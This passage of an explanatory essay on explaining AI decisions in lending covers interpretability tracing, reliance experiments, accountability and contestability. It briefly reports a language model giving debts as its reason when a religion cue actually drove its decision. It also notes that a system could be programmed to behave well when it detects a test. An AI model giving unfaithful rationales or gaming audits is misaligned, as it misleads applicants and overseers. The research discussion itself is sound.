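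The researchers first looked for meaningful patterns in the network's activity. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the activity of the first using 30 million patterns, only a few of which are active at once. (Researchers call these patterns features, but they are not inputs like income.) They labelled each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. In this case, they found active patterns for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word didn't appear in the description.

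A list of active patterns doesn't show how the network used them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that much of a model's behaviour comes from many components interacting across its layers. The second step was therefore to trace which patterns strengthened which others. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia patterns, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia patterns then promoted "visual disturbances".

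This tracing used the second network, an imperfect copy, so the third step was an experiment on the original. The researchers suppressed the preeclampsia patterns and ran the model again. Its most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct diseases, whose patterns had also been active as an alternative diagnosis. This is much better evidence than a written rationale, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

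But it explains only part of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the network did. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that this is true even for short, simple prompts, and a loan file is much longer. The method also takes as given which parts of the text the network drew on at each point, without explaining why. A refused applicant might want to know that, for instance why their debts counted for more than their savings.

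Lenders also need access to the network. Anthropic (2025) released its tracing tools for models whose weights are public, but a lender that pays to use a closed model over the internet can't inspect the model's network.

Knowledge of a network's internals may be more useful for correcting a bias than for explaining a refusal. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average internal activity on texts about Black and White people, which gave them a direction, u, associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read each résumé, they changed its activity v to

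v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the activity points in the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every résumé has the same neutral value in that direction. In four open models, racial gaps of up to 11 percentage points fell below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The cost was a drop of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge.

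Other researchers use such methods to train models to give better explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict, among other things, whether removing part of a text would change the answer. A model trained to make these predictions about itself was generally more accurate than other models trained to make them about it. But the training examples came from existing interpretability methods, so a model could also learn those methods' mistakes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that there is also no fixed set of correct explanations to train on, because the correct explanation depends on the model and can change during training. Even after training on example explanations, models struggled to state influences that they had correctly identified.

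### What to tell the applicant

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan applicant whose debts are 40% of their income, and gives the debts as its main reason. If the lender's only evidence for that reason is the model's explanation, it can't truthfully write, "We refused your application because of your debts." It can instead write, "An AI system recommended refusal and gave your debts as its main reason. We have checked that your debts equal 40% of your income."

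A loan officer can also check whether the lender's policy treats debts of 40% as grounds for refusal, and whether other applicants with similar debts got loans. The second check matters because a model can count the same debts against one applicant and not another, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If the reason passes both checks and the officer adopts it, the lender has a justification it can defend, even though nobody knows exactly what happened in the network.

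The lender can also test the reason by changing the debts in the file and running the model again. One run isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). After 50 runs of each version, the lender might be able to write, "The system recommended approval in 3 of 50 runs with your actual debts, and in 46 of 50 with debts at 32% of your income." This is a counterfactual explanation that accounts for the model's randomness, and an auditor with access to the same model could check it.

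The lender can't rule out an influence such as religion just because the model's explanation didn't mention it, and the same is true of other black boxes. Religion could have affected the decision about this applicant even if changing it in thousands of test applications made almost no difference on average.

A lender can avoid much of this trouble by using the language model for a smaller task. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, which then calculates the answer. In the same way, a language model could read the bank statements and fill in the applicant's income, debts, missed payments and years of credit history, and the lender's old formula could then calculate the score of 26. The sum would be an exact explanation of the score, and the applicant would only have to check four numbers. This method wouldn't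 help an employer who wants to know whether a cover letter shows enthusiasm, because the employer has no such formula.

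## Do explanations help people know when to trust an AI system?

Suppose the lender's software recommends approving or refusing each application, and a loan officer makes the final decision by following the recommendation or overriding it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing mostly about institutions and professions, has argued that people need well-placed trust rather than more trust, because trusting something untrustworthy is a mistake. By that reasoning, an explanation should not be judged by how much it increases the officer's trust.

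Trust is the officer's attitude towards the system, while trustworthiness is a fact about the system, such as how often its recommendations are right. Reliance is what the officer does with those recommendations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times.

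### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications and the AI gives the right recommendation in 80 of them. The table shows what the officer might do with and without explanations.

| | Officer follows the AI | Officer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | Appropriate: 68 without, 74 with | Underreliance: 12 without, 6 with |
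| AI wrong (20 cases) | Overreliance: 8 without, 14 with | Appropriate: 12 without, 6 with |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the AI in 88 cases instead of 76, and would probably report trusting it more. But the officer makes 80 correct decisions either way (68 + 12 without explanations, 74 + 6 with them), because the explanations prevent six mistakes and cause six others. The AI alone would also have got 80 right, so the officer doesn't improve the total. Researchers call it "complementary performance" when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

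Some of this agreement isn't really reliance, because the officer would have made the same decision anyway. To separate the two, most recent experiments ask people to decide once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

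Suppose the officer's first decision matches the AI's in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, and the officer never changes a decision that matches the AI's. Without explanations, the officer accepts right advice in 8 of the remaining 20 cases (40%) and resists wrong advice in 12 of the remaining 15 (80%). With explanations, the first rate rises to 70% and the second falls to 40%. The officer is now more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, but is no better at telling them apart.

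Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, objects to judging reliance by results. Two people might submit identical loan applications and get identical AI recommendations, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and overridden it in the other, though nothing distinguished them. Fok would call reliance appropriate if the officer follows the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right, given what they could know at the time, and their own judgment otherwise. That seems the fairer way to judge an individual decision. Counting results still makes sense over many decisions, and most experimenters do it.

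### Prices, reviews and patients

When people can read a model, its explanation is certain to be true. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether such a model gives the best results. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, but everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments.

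In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box did in theirs. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than the black-box group did, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better on average by accepting them.

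The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when people saw a note on the screen that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the weights had given people too much to look at. This is compatible with the story of the asthma error, because researchers found that error by studying a whole model before anyone used it, while the people in these experiments were estimating the price of a single apartment.

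Researchers had reported many experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the experiments they listed, the AI was more accurate alone than with a person involved. In an experiment on loan defaults, for example, people with the AI's help scored 0.682 on a scale where unaided people scored 0 and the AI alone scored 1. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it, even a bad explanation, will raise their accuracy.

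Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. When judging whether the writer of a beer review liked the beer, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage reached 89%, which is complementary performance. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or on logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) either.

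These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it lowered accuracy when the answer was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

The participants in these experiments were online workers, but a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals. It asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them got AI predictions with explanations and 231 got predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives their accuracy without AI as about 73%. An unbiased model raised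 accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. With a biased model, accuracy fell significantly, even among clinicians who had the explanations.

In another experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important pixels. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

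Some studies do report clear gains, but it matters which cases they include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. This design can detect underreliance but not overreliance, because even a misleading explanation would get a perfect score if it persuaded everyone to follow the advice.

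### Explanations written by language models

Most explanations in these experiments were highlights, weights or maps. Language models can now write explanations in fluent paragraphs, and two experiments from 2026 tested whether these work better.

The first, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. Its 27 participants solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the picture.

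| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Participants would have done much better by copying the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

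The same researchers got a very different result on LSAT questions. They compared four groups of 20 people, all advised by an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5%, more than the AI itself. They followed right answers more often (89.2% of the time against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). A good explanation should do both, though the groups were small and people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Explanations by human experts helped much less (55.5% right), and it is unclear why. Cohen and colleagues took those explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so their length may be part of the reason.

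*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks much closer to lending. Its 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

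None of the styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words.

Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments. It found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. Researchers therefore need to explain the occasional success, like the one on the LSAT questions, as much as the failures.

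### When checking is cheap

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a choice about effort. In a simplified version of their account, a person will check the AI's answer if

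cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake

If the AI is wrong in one case in five, and catching a mistake is worth 30 minutes of an officer's time, then a check is worth at most six minutes. Going through the whole file takes 20 minutes, so the officer accepts the recommendation without checking it. An explanation changes this only if the officer can use it to check the recommendation in less than six minutes.

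Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people and a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. The explanation was a line showing the route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers.

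Changing the effort needed to check an answer also had the predicted effect. When the explanation described the route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a small group of 15 accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

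Fok applies a similar idea to a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, for example by quoting a passage that contained it, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, no such gain was clearly due to the explanation. Verifiability matches the gains closely, but Fok classified the explanations after the results were known, and another reader might classify some of them differently.

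On this account, an explanation can help with a single decision without describing the model faithfully. A maze route is useful if it leads to the exit, whether or not the AI found the exit that way. Conversely, the weights in the apartment experiment were exactly what the model used, but they didn't show what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was worth.

The account can also explain why people did so well on the LSAT questions, since a reader can check a logical argument step by step. But Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on questions from the same test. Whether an explanation is easy to check probably depends on how it is written, so it would be better to measure how long checking takes than to guess from the type of task.

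### Making people stop and think

If people skip checking an AI's suggestions because it takes effort, a designer can try to make skipping harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

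These three obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the obstacles also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to intervene only when people needed it. Doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions rated their trust in a mostly simulated AI from 0 to 10 after every case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

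The researchers then showed reasons for the AI's answer only when trust was below 5, and reasons to doubt it only when trust was above 8. Final decisions improved by 10% to 19% at low trust and by 8% to 20% at high trust. These figures cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI, so the overall gain was smaller. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

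This is promising, but low trust isn't always a bias to correct. An officer may distrust a system because it keeps making mistakes, and a system that responds to doubt with stronger arguments could then do harm. The method also requires people to report their trust after each case, because the researchers could not predict it well enough from behaviour.

### What a loan officer can check

A loan officer's job is more like the income and exam predictions than the maze, because nobody can check today whether an applicant will repay. An explanation might accurately show that a short credit history took eight points off the score, but the officer still wouldn't know whether this applicant is a bad risk.

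The officer can, however, check the facts that went into the score. If the explanation gives the date of the missed payment, the officer can check it against the applicant's bank statement in a minute or two. If the applicant paid on time, correcting the record would turn the refusal into an approval. A language model that reads the statements could also give the page and line for every figure it extracts. This kind of explanation helps the officer catch errors in the data, but not errors in what the model has learned from past loans.

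Knowing what the model leaves out would also help the officer. An officer who learns that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month has a reason to override a score based on the current salary. Without such a reason, overriding a model that predicts better than officers do will usually make decisions worse. A warning that an application is unusual might help more than a full list of weights, as it did with the apartments. A probability beside each recommendation is easy to add, although probabilities didn't improve accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions. The lender could also require officers to record their own decision first, perhaps only for scores near the pass mark, since doing so for every file would take a lot of time.

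It is unclear how far these findings apply in a bank. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Loan officers know more about credit than online workers do, so they may notice more mistakes. But they also review far more cases, and if the AI is rarely wrong, they may stop checking. Participants often learn the right answer within seconds, whereas an officer may wait years to see a loan go bad. The bonus in the maze experiment suggests that incentives also matter, and a lender that rewards officers for the number of files they finish discourages them from checking the AI's work.

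The lender's own records are also incomplete, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can mix test applications in with the real ones, some with a planted error, such as a mistyped income, and some without. It can then compare officers who see explanations with officers who don't, to test whether seeing explanations helps officers catch the errors and whether it also leads them to override correct recommendations.

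## What does accountability need from an explanation?

Even a loan officer who relies on the software sensibly will pass on some of its mistakes, and somebody then has to answer for them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European government, where the forum might be a parliament, a court or an auditor.

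When a lender refuses a loan, the lender is the actor. The applicant can ask questions but can rarely do much if the answers are bad, so the forum usually has to be someone with more power, such as a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. The consequences don't have to be formal. Bovens notes that many ombudsmen have no power to punish but are still very effective at getting people redress.

An explanation gives the forum information that helps it ask better questions, but it doesn't create the forum, oblige the lender to answer or impose consequences if the answers are poor. A lender could publish its whole scoring formula and remain unaccountable if nobody with authority examined it, which is why Bovens denies that transparency is enough. A forum can also hold a lender to account without a good explanation of the model, for example by requiring the lender to reconsider any refusal it can't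 justify.

### Causes and justifications

Bovens's actor has to explain and, separately, to justify. A lender explains a refusal by giving its cause: "The missed payment took ten points off your score, which left you below the pass mark." It starts to justify the refusal when it adds that people who have missed payments default more often, and that it shouldn't lend to people who are likely to default. A lender that took off ten points for a foreign place of birth could explain its refusals fully and still have no justification for them.

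In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that people refused credit need a justification more than a technical explanation. Legal theorists have long distinguished how a judge reaches a decision, which may involve intuition and bias, from the legal reasons given in the judgment. Nobody expects a record of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, but Górski thinks explainable AI often offers applicants something similar. A judge who relies on an expert witness has to do more than report what the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank relying on a credit score should likewise set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that connects them.

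Such a justification would make a much better refusal letter than a list of weights. But someone can write a respectable justification for almost any decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. In the loan experiments described earlier, though, a language model cited an applicant's debts when a sentence about religion had changed the decision. A forum that saw only the justification would have approved of it. The forum needs an explanation to find out what the lender did, as well as a justification to judge whether the lender should have done it.

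### A moral right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanations because of their interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. A loan applicant who knows that a missed payment lowers their score by ten points can object to the rule, avoid missing another payment, or point out that the record is wrong.

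Vredenburgh's first real case comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Teachers in Houston took a similar complaint to court. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their case proceed because they had no meaningful way to check the scores that threatened their jobs.

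Vredenburgh holds that an interest supports a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden of the right is tolerable. The interest in self-advocacy is important when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Someone whom every bank refuses to lend to may never own a home, whereas most people can easily do without a particular shop's store card.

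Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of wrongdoing might be enough for accountability without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of a bad test score. They would need the employer's reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job.

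Keeping costs down is the hardest condition to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what people need, while tailoring one to each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. Such a description can let people see a mistake without reading the code. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had rightly claimed benefits.

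That works because the rule was simple. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, but these can match a network's decisions while misrepresenting how it reached them. The right would therefore be easier to honour with an interpretable model.

Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes are better evidence than explanations of whether a lender treats immigrants worse than others. But a lender with excellent overall results may still have recorded one applicant's payments wrongly, and overall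 statistics won't help that applicant find out.

### Are people any less opaque?

Loan officers are opaque too, since the reasons they give may not be the ones they acted on. Zerilli and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and Huang and Grote (2026) describe it in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* as a concern about a possible double standard between algorithms and traditional ways of making decisions.

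Vredenburgh largely accepts the premise that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, and concludes that the right to an explanation applies to both, so there is no double standard. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) instead gives three reasons for holding algorithms to a higher standard: they repeat the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their exact scores make precise tests possible. For example, a lender can change one figure in an application, such as income, and run the model again, but a loan officer can't forget the original application and judge the new one afresh.

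The objection is strong against demands to explain everything that happens inside a network, since nobody asks this of people. It is much weaker against a demand for the applicant's recorded figures, the pass mark and a second run of the model. It also points to the risk that, if lenders could avoid strict duties by going back to unaided human judgement, some applicants would get less consistent decisions and no better reasons.

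### Does an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Supporters of explainable AI often promise that explanations will let people contest decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) tests this promise mathematically. It calls a loan refusal mistaken if the applicant's chance of repaying is above the lender's own threshold for approval.

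One example uses real German loan records. A model refused an applicant but would have approved the same person for a loan about 3% larger. This seemingly absurd result proves that the model is wrong about at least one of the two loans, but not, as the applicant might think, that the refusal was a mistake.

A counterexample adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each applicant's finances and equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve anyone above 0.5, but its model gives people below 0.5 an estimate that is double their true chance.

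| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

A rejected applicant may learn that the model would have approved someone almost identical. The mistake is that approval, because both should have been refused. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. For example, if LIME shows that a higher income lowers the score, the model's estimates may be wrong for some similar applicants even though its decisions for all of them are correct.

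They then identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the lender used a wrong figure. Another is disagreement among equally good models. If a lender trains 25 models by the same procedure, and 15 would refuse an applicant while 10 would approve, then at least 10 of the 25 must be wrong, whichever decision is right. In general, and assuming the recorded figures are correct,

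chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

which is 40% in this case. This doesn't mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusing was right, the lender happened to choose one of the 15 models that got it right. But the applicant can fairly object that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, and the lender would need some reason to prefer its model to the other 24.

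The remaining kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe is information the model did not use. A student whom software flags for cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant can produce a contract for a better-paid job. If a lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, considering such facts as well will not increase its mistakes on average. This assumes that the lender learns the facts about every applicant, but applicants will mention a new job and keep quiet about a coming redundancy. The lender also has no model for the new information, so the applicant has to argue that it matters.

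All this concerns what it takes to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard for starting a review, which requires only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error. The odd result about the larger loan would probably meet it. A regulator could reasonably use the lower standard for having a person review a case and the higher one for changing the result.

### A missed payment that never happened

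How much an explanation helps depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose somebody recorded the applicant's missed payment by mistake, so the score should have been 36 rather than 26.

A counterfactual explanation might not reveal the mistake. If the letter says that an income of €36,000 would have been enough, the applicant has no reason to think about missed payments. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a bank miscalculates a mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio. She will notice the error if the counterfactual mentions that ratio, but a program that searches for the smallest change may well return a different factor.

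Huang and Grote propose showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model with corrected figures. The applicant then has a very strong case, because the lender could reject it only by disputing the correction or doubting its own model. A bank statement would settle whether the correction is right. For this kind of complaint, a list of the four recorded figures is more useful than an explanation of how the model combined them.

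### An accurate record and an unfair rule

Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but was in hospital at the time. The record is accurate and the lender has applied its rule correctly, so running the model again would only confirm the decision.

The applicant might argue that the rule is reasonable in general but doesn't fit their case. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model puts a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. That makes sense for most vegans, who get less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much. From the explanation, he can see which assumption to challenge, but he needs a good deal of medical knowledge to do it, and an explanation that mentioned his age instead would not have helped him. A loan applicant could similarly argue that a missed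 payment usually suggests money trouble, and send a letter from the hospital to show that theirs did not.

The applicant might instead think the rule is unfair to everyone, perhaps because ten points is far too many for one late payment. Freiesleben and colleagues set such complaints aside because they judge decisions by the lender's own standards. Here the applicant needs the kind of justification Górski and Vredenburgh want, including the reasons for the ten points and the pass mark. It would help to know how often people with one missed payment go on to default, which the lender can find out but the applicant can't.

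Even someone with a winning argument needs a person who can act on it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail: people may get no reasons, no evidence, nowhere to complain, no standard for deciding the complaint, or no correction if they win. Better explanations fix only the first. If the lender's complaints department can hear about the hospital but has no authority to override the score, the applicant will lose however good the explanation was.

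### A rule applied unequally

Finally, suppose the applicant suspects the lender would have approved someone else with the same finances. A fixed formula always gives the same figures the same score. Unequal treatment can still come from a larger model that also uses features such as place of birth, from the randomness of a language model, or from officers who override refusals for only some applicants.

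A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that if an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white, he has grounds to demand a review, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough. But the employer chooses which counterfactual to send him, and has an incentive to mention the experience. Ruling out discrimination would also take many counterfactuals, because features can matter in combination. A candidate who is neither white nor a man might still have been rejected if only her race or only her gender had been different, but got an interview if both had been. With ten suspect features, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

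Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose the counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker. The number of queries would be limited, because somebody with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model. Stewart proposes a similar but more detailed right. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to run up to 50 altered applications through the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42, below its pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though she wouldn't automatically get the job.

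Such tests have limits. A company could program its system to behave well whenever it detects a test, as Stewart acknowledges, so regulators would need to make unannounced checks. Changing the place of birth also won't reveal discrimination through a stand-in such as a short credit history. And no test of the model will show that an officer makes exceptions for some applicants, so somebody has to compare the applicant's file with similar ones to find that out.

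Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained some evidence about the system's behaviour succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Among challengers with evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none.

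The survey can't show that access to evidence wins cases, and Stewart doesn't claim that it does. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. A single researcher classified all the cases, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A strong case could therefore count as one with access almost by definition. The group without evidence is also tiny, with 11 or 13 cases depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The survey is better evidence for the more modest claim that people have lost cases despite receiving detailed explanations.

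### The lender must answer, but the vendor has the evidence

So far the lender has been able to rerun its own model. Many deployers, the organisations that use AI systems to make decisions, buy the system from a developer and can't rerun it. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time an applicant complains about a refusal, and then there may be nothing left to test. Górski adds that each company may understand only its own part of the system, because of trade secrets or poor communication.

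Bovens calls a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for what. One solution is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it sort out responsibility internally. In lending, the lender would answer for the refusal no matter who built the model, so the applicant wouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake. This is fair to the applicant, but it doesn't give the lender any evidence it is missing.

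Stewart would require organisations to keep logs for three years, and would count missing evidence against whoever should have preserved it. Contracts would pass these duties on to suppliers. A lender using the old formula could comply by keeping each applicant's four figures, the formula and the pass mark. A lender that buys a neural network needs its vendor to keep every version that has made a decision and rerun any of them on request, and must put this in the contract before any applicant complains.

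## How does an ethical principle become a requirement that can be tested?

Accountability is too broad for an auditor to test directly. Someone first has to work out what it means for a particular organisation. For a lender, it might include a contract clause that obliges a vendor to keep every version of its model. An auditor can test that requirement by asking for last March's version and seeing whether the vendor produces it. Whoever turns the principle into a requirement makes moral choices, and the finished text usually doesn't record them.

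### The principles that keep recurring

Organisations have published more than 100 sets of AI principles, according to the ethicist Cansu Canca in Communications of the ACM's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 such documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, with transparency the most common. The meanings of these terms varied considerably between documents.

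Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, worried that so many lists would create a "market for principles", where organisations choose the ones they like. They took six prominent documents containing 47 principles and found that all 47 fitted under five headings. Four are standard principles of medical ethics, established by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. The fifth is "explicability", which covers both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" All six documents included some version of it, under names such as transparency and intelligibility. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the documents came from Western democracies or international initiatives, so the overlap isn't evidence of worldwide agreement.

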